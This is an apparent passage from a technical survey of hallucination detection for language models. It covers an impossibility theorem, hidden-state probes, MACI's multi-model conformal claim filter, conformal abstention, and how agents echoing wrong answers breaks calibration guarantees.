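Karbasi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, a detector that is shown only true statements usually can't work. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. One of these sets, K, describes the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. G is the set of statements a model can produce, and the model hallucinates if any of them are outside K. The detector receives the members of K one at a time, in any order, and after each one it outputs whether the model hallucinates. It can also check whether a statement belongs to any given set on the list, and whether it belongs to G. It succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some point on.

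They prove (Theorem 2.1) that a successful detector exists exactly when some method can eventually identify K from the same true statements. One half of the proof turns a detector into such a method. The method rules out every world that lacks a statement already seen, then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a model's output. If a world contains all of K and something more, the extra statements count as hallucinations, so the detector eventually rejects that world. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible, and few collections of worlds meet her conditions.

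A simple example (not from the paper) shows the problem. The model produces every possible statement, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All of them are true in world 0, and exactly one is false in each other world.

An adversary reads out statements in order. The list fits world 0, so the detector must eventually declare the model free of hallucinations, say after statement 50. The adversary then skips 51 and continues with 52. The list now also fits the world where 51 is false, so the detector must eventually change its verdict. Once it does, the adversary reads out 51 and repeats the process with a later statement. Every statement eventually appears, so the list is valid for world 0, but the detector never settles on a verdict.

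Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number. They state that detection is impossible there, but the smallest number in the list eventually identifies the world. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't depend on the example.

If the detector instead receives every possible statement, each correctly labelled true or false, detection is always possible (Theorem 2.3). The detector only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labelled false.

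The theorem's setting is far from that of a real claim filter. It has no prompts, labelling errors or limits on computation, and the detector decides whether the model ever hallucinates, not which claim is false. The detector may also take arbitrarily long to succeed. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that is right most of the time, and an informative score only has to be that accurate. It supports training probes on labelled false claims, but it doesn't show how many labels are enough or whether a probe will generalise from them.

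### Access to weights and labels

A probe requires a model's hidden states, so anyone can train one for an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model usually can't. They could instead run its answers through an open model and probe that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models and found that the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model's probe scored its own answers. This method requires running a second model, and the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some correct facts. If a provider reveals token probabilities, customers can use the margin between "YES" and "NO" without access to hidden states.

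LoRA probes need more than read access, because the adapters also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalising differences from the original model. With the penalty, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUROC of 0.89, and an automatic judge slightly preferred the modified model's answers. The conformal threshold would still have to be calibrated on the modified model's answers.

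Training a probe takes a manageable number of labels. For three of the five models, 2,000 labelled answers each were enough for LoRA probes to reach AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on long factual answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own.

Wrong training labels only make a probe less informative, while the guarantee depends on the calibration labels. A team could therefore have a language model label thousands of training answers and pay people to check the much smaller calibration set.

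## Combining predictors and withholding whole answers

Sampling, stated confidence and probes each miss some false claims. If they miss different ones, a filter that combines several scores might keep more text. Cherian and colleagues had earlier kept some more text on medical questions by training a weighted sum of four scores. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, by Kangjun Noh and colleagues, presents a filter called MACI that averages ratings from three language models, uses them differently, and sets a separate threshold for each group of answers.

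### Multiplying claim scores

Earlier filters summarise each calibration answer by the score of its highest-scoring false claim. MACI uses a running product. It sorts the claims from highest score to lowest, multiplies the scores in that order, and keeps the longest list for which

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k ≥ τ.

If the scores were true probabilities and errors were independent, this product would be the probability that every claim on the list is true.

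The Marie Curie answer from the first section had scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.40, so the running products are 0.95, 0.87, 0.79, 0.66, 0.52, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.09. With τ = 0.75, MACI keeps the first three claims. A random draw then adds the fourth with 29% probability, which lowers the calculated chance of an error-free answer from 0.79 to exactly 0.75. In calibration, this answer would contribute 0.52 (ignoring the random draw), because any higher threshold excludes the false claim that Curie died in Paris.

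Multiplying the claims' scores makes the filter stricter with long answers. Suppose τ = 0.9 and every claim scores 0.99. The filter keeps all the claims in a ten-claim answer, but only ten in a thirty-claim answer. A filter that applied a single cutoff to each claim's score would keep either all the claims in both answers or none of them.

Calibration sets τ by the usual rank argument, so the guarantee holds for any scores. Noh and colleagues prove that with perfect scores and independent errors, their rule keeps as much text as possible while giving every answer the same chance of being clean. However, their appendix describes code that uses a different rule, which starts from the least confident claim and multiplies the estimated probabilities that claims are false. Calibration can make this rule valid too, but the proof about keeping the most text doesn't cover it.

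They also prove a bound that links retention to the quality of the score. For a simple cutoff, using an estimated score instead of the true probability changes retention by at most a constant times the mean squared error raised to the power b/(b + 2). The number b is larger when fewer claims have true probabilities close to the cutoff. If b is 1, halving the mean squared error lowers the bound by only about a fifth. The bound also assumes a fixed cutoff, whereas calibration would be able to lower the cutoff with a better score, so the bound is of little use for predicting how much more text a real filter would keep.

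### Three models and separate thresholds

MACI scores each claim with a weighted average of ratings from 0 to 1 by Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. It chooses the weights on labelled data to minimise the share of false claims that pass when the cutoff lets through a fixed, high share of true claims. This improves the score at lenient cutoffs, but a strict filter lets through a smaller share of true claims. At a 90% target, MACI kept only half of all medical claims, so weights chosen for its actual cutoff might have worked better.

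The three models often disagreed about which false claims to reject, which makes averaging them useful. Retention rose as Noh and colleagues added a second model and then a third.

Each group of answers has its own weights and threshold, so the guarantee holds within each group. One grouping sorts the medical questions by whether they ask for information, an interpretation of symptoms, or advice on what to do. Another uses a risk index that rises with an answer's length and with words such as "always", and falls with phrases such as "according to". In a test with 24 groups, coverage varied widely between runs because each group had few calibration answers. Merging similar groups made coverage steadier, but the exact guarantee for each group no longer held.

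### How much MACI kept

The table shows the share of all claims retained at a 90% target. Noh and colleagues reused the medical answers and biographies from Cherian and colleagues and added ExpertQA, in which specialists judged answers to questions from their own fields.

| Dataset | Mohri and Hashimoto's filter | Cherian and colleagues' filter | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
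| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| ExpertQA | 13% | 17% | 15% |

On ExpertQA, only 85% of the answers from Cherian and colleagues' filter were clean, so it isn't fair to compare its 17% with MACI's 15%. MACI's figure is also doubtful, because the same experiment reports 21% to 22% for each of the three subject areas that make up the dataset.

The figures for Mohri and Hashimoto's filter are too low to be a useful baseline. SelfCheckGPT with a fixed cutoff kept 97% of the claims in these data and left 56% of medical answers and 12% of biographies clean, so about half of the medical answers and a tenth of the biographies were probably clean before filtering. At those rates, a random score would keep about 15% of medical claims and 5% of biographical ones, by the formula from the worked calculation. Cherian and colleagues had kept 24% of medical claims with the frequency score.

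Tied scores could explain the difference. On ExpertQA, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept about 13% of claims and left 91% of answers clean whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%. A threshold that can't separate tied scores would give the same results at all three targets. The filter also missed the 95% target, which suggests that the experiment didn't break ties with random noise, although Mohri and Hashimoto had done so.

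A fairer test gave all three filters the same frequency score. Averaged equally over the three risk groups, Cherian and colleagues' filter kept 34% of medical claims at the 90% target and MACI kept 44%. When ratings from three large models replaced the frequency score, MACI kept 46%. Most of its advantage on these questions therefore came from the product rule and the separate thresholds, and only about two points came from the change of score. The product rule may also benefit from breaking some ties, since each extra claim usually lowers the product.

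MACI also compares well with the version of Cherian and colleagues' filter that lets the error level vary. On biographies, both kept just over a quarter of claims, but 90% of MACI's answers were clean, compared with 72% of the other filter's.

The three-model score saves time. Scoring and filtering 500 biographies took about 10 minutes with MACI and 27 minutes with Cherian and colleagues' filter, which has to sample new answers. But Llama-3.3-70B is the only scorer listed for the timing test. Three models running in parallel could take about as long as one, but they would use more compute.

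### When averaging helps

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, average several scores from one language model, prompting it with a different selection of labelled examples for each score. On seven tasks, this cut the retained text by up to about 50% at the same coverage. The gain can't be compared with MACI's because their guarantee is about keeping a document's relevant sentences, not removing false claims. A better score therefore lets their filter delete more, whereas a better claim score lets a claim filter delete less.

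Their explanation of why averaging works does carry over, because a claim filter's threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose one scorer gives 0.78 to the false claim that Curie died in Paris and 0.40 to the false claim that she discovered uranium, while another gives them 0.40 and 0.70. The averages are 0.59 and 0.55, so the highest score for a false claim is lower than with either scorer alone. If both scorers had rated the Paris claim highest, at 0.78 and 0.70, its average would be 0.74, which is worse than using the second scorer alone. Averaging therefore helps when the scorers' worst mistakes are on different claims, provided the true claims keep their high scores. Huang and colleagues also prove that the possible gain from each additional scorer shrinks roughly in proportion to the number already in use.

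Hidden-state probes are natural candidates for such a combination. CROP used internal signals in its combined score for mathematical steps, but no published conformal filter seems to score the claims of a factual answer with a probe. The earlier estimate that a LoRA probe would let a filter keep about 59% of true claims therefore remains untested.

### Withholding the whole answer

A short answer often contains only one claim, so filtering it amounts to deciding whether to answer or abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, samples several answers to a question and has the model judge how similar they are. The more they agree, the higher the confidence score. As described in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), the system abstains whenever this score is below a cutoff. Calibration sets the cutoff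 much as in CROP, but counts wrong answers instead of prefixes that contain an error. This guarantees that the system gives a wrong answer to at most a share α of all questions, on average. Abstentions count as successes, so the guarantee doesn't limit the share of wrong answers among the answers the system gives.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and α is 0.1. With a random score, the system could answer only a quarter of the questions, and 40% of its answers would still be wrong. With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.8, it could answer 52% of the questions, and 19% of those answers would be wrong. A "10% hallucination rate" can therefore mean that nearly a fifth of the answers readers see are wrong.

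In the experiments, the method kept the hallucination rate within its limit on several question sets. On Temporal Sequences, which has long answers, it abstained significantly less often than methods using log-probabilities. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, it performed about as well as those methods.

### Choosing how many questions to answer

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about how often the system is right when it answers. In their procedure, the user instead chooses the share of questions the system answers, and the procedure estimates how accurate those answers will be.

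The first part needs no labels. To answer half of all questions, the procedure sorts the calibration questions by uncertainty and puts the cutoff in the middle. By the rank argument, the probability that a new question falls below the cutoff is 50% or slightly more.

The second part uses Bayes' rule:

P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered).

Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 calibration questions right, and 450 of those 600 fall below the cutoff. The bound is then 0.749 × 0.600/0.501, or 89.7%. This is close to 450/501, the accuracy on the calibration questions that the system would answer.

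The second part isn't a true guarantee, because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its accuracy on all questions. If the model happens to do better on the calibration set than it would on all questions, the bound is too high. Xu and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset for calibration, which is about 80 questions for TruthfulQA. Accuracy measured on so few questions can easily be off by five percentage points.

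Their uncertainty score comes from hidden states. It measures how much the layers' MLP blocks, which are thought to store factual knowledge, contribute to each token's hidden state and how far they change its direction. It also measures how closely the hidden state resembles those from questions the model answered correctly. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers combines these measures with the token's probability.

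Over six question sets answered by Gemma-3-4B, the score's AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy. Suppose a model would get half the questions right, and it answers only the half with the best scores. If the scores are normally distributed, about 72% of the answers it gives would be correct with an AUROC of 0.79, and about 59% with an AUROC of 0.63. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their score with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, so it isn't clear that the geometric measures are better than raw hidden states.

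They report that 75.0% of the answers given were correct on average, but don't state what share of questions that figure covers. They tested shares from 10% to 90%, and accuracy falls toward the model's usual level as the system answers more questions. Without the share answered, the 75% shows little about how useful the system is.

### Turning several scores into p-values

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines scores without training weights. Its detector flags questions that a model is likely to answer wrongly, so a false alarm means flagging a question that the model answers correctly. The calibration set contains only correctly answered questions, and a higher score is stronger evidence of a wrong answer.

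For each score, the detector computes a conformal p-value:

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one)/(n + 1).

If 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A small p-value means few correctly answered questions look this suspicious.

Testing four scores gives four chances of a false alarm, so the detector uses an adapted form of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. For a 10% false alarm rate, it compares the smallest of the four p-values with about 0.012, the second smallest with 0.024, the third with 0.036 and the largest with 0.048. (A small safety margin, omitted here, lowers these limits.) It flags the question if any p-value is within its limit. With p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.60, the smallest is above its limit of 0.012 but the second smallest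 is below its limit of 0.024, so the detector flags the question, though neither of these two moderately suspicious scores would have been enough alone.

With a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ over the draw of that set. This protects correct answers but doesn't guarantee that any hallucinations are caught. Sinha's detector had the opposite guarantee, which limited missed hallucinations but not false alarms.

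Li, Magesh and Veeravalli didn't test this guarantee directly. They adjusted the limits until the measured false alarm rate was 10%, and they acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions were too few for the strong guarantee. At that rate, the combined detector caught 82% to 91% of hallucinations on TriviaQA, depending on the model, and 57% to 71% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. It never beat the best single score by more than 1.4 percentage points, and on CoQA it was always slightly worse, but it protects against choosing a bad score. For example, word overlap between samples was the best score for two models on CoQA but caught only 30% to 57% of hallucinations on TriviaQA.

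The labels probably make detection look easier than it is. A question counted as correct only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough words with the reference. A question the model got right 15 times therefore counted as a hallucination, and scores based on disagreement between samples can easily detect such cases.

### What withholding cost an image-question system

An uncalibrated system shows how many correct answers abstention can lose when a model is usually wrong. Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, entered a competition on questions about photographs, many of them taken with smart glasses. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and "I don't know" scored zero. They trained logistic regression probes on the internal states of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and withheld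 any answer that the probes scored as too risky.

| System | Correct | Hallucinated | Unanswered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.7% | 73.5% | 5.8% | −0.528 |
| Hidden-state probes | 9.9% | 8.9% | 81.2% | 0.010 |
| Hidden states and attention heads | 8.2% | 4.5% | 87.3% | 0.036 |

The hidden-state probes removed 88% of the hallucinations and 52% of the correct answers. Withholding answers at random to reach the same 8.9% of questions with hallucinations would have left 2.5% with correct answers, so the probes were clearly informative. They also did better than a cutoff on token probabilities, which left correct answers to 6.4% of questions and hallucinations on 8.4%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these results would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78 for the hidden-state probes and 0.82 for the version with attention heads added.

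Even so, the submitted version, which used both, scored barely above zero, the score of a system that never answers. It still finished fifth. Nakamizo and colleagues chose the cutoff that scored best on a public test set, so the cutoff doesn't guarantee any error rate. On the private test for the first task, the system hallucinated on 5.2% of questions and answered 8.8% correctly. Conformal calibration could have put a limit on the hallucination rate, but with the same probes it couldn't have produced more correct answers without allowing more hallucinations.

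### When a model sees other agents' answers

All of these thresholds depend on scores behaving in use as they did in calibration. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show how this condition can fail when several models work together. They calibrated four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. The procedure returned a set of options that contained the correct one 90% of the time. They then asked the models comparable questions after showing them a made-up conversation in which the other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

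Coverage fell to 73.9%. The questions came from the same source as before, but the models now gave the correct options lower probabilities. In one run, the correct option dropped out of the set for 19.8% of questions and entered it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. When the other agents disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose slightly above the target.

Hu and Su also combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions where its confidence was only just high enough for the set to include the correct option. Coverage on these questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%.

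The usual corrections for shifted data don't help. Reweighting the calibration questions changes nothing, because the mix of questions is the same. Calibrating each model separately still left coverage well below the target for three of the four models, at 61% to 74%, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. Hu and Su suggest measuring in advance how often a model abandons a correct answer under such pressure. This rate ranked the models by loss of coverage fairly well.

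They didn't test claim filters, but a frequency score could fail in the same way. If a model reads the same false statement from several agents before writing each new sample, the statement may recur in every sample and score as highly as a true one.

Recalibrating on answers given under pressure brought coverage back to 90.0%, but it requires knowing in advance which questions will come with misleading answers. It also increased the average set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. As a result, a system that acts alone only when one option remains, and otherwise asks a person, would ask far more often. It acted alone on 44.6% of questions without pressure and on 3.6% after recalibration. Scoring the options before the model reads any other answers would avoid the shift, but would also lose the benefit of correct advice, which had raised coverage to about 94%.
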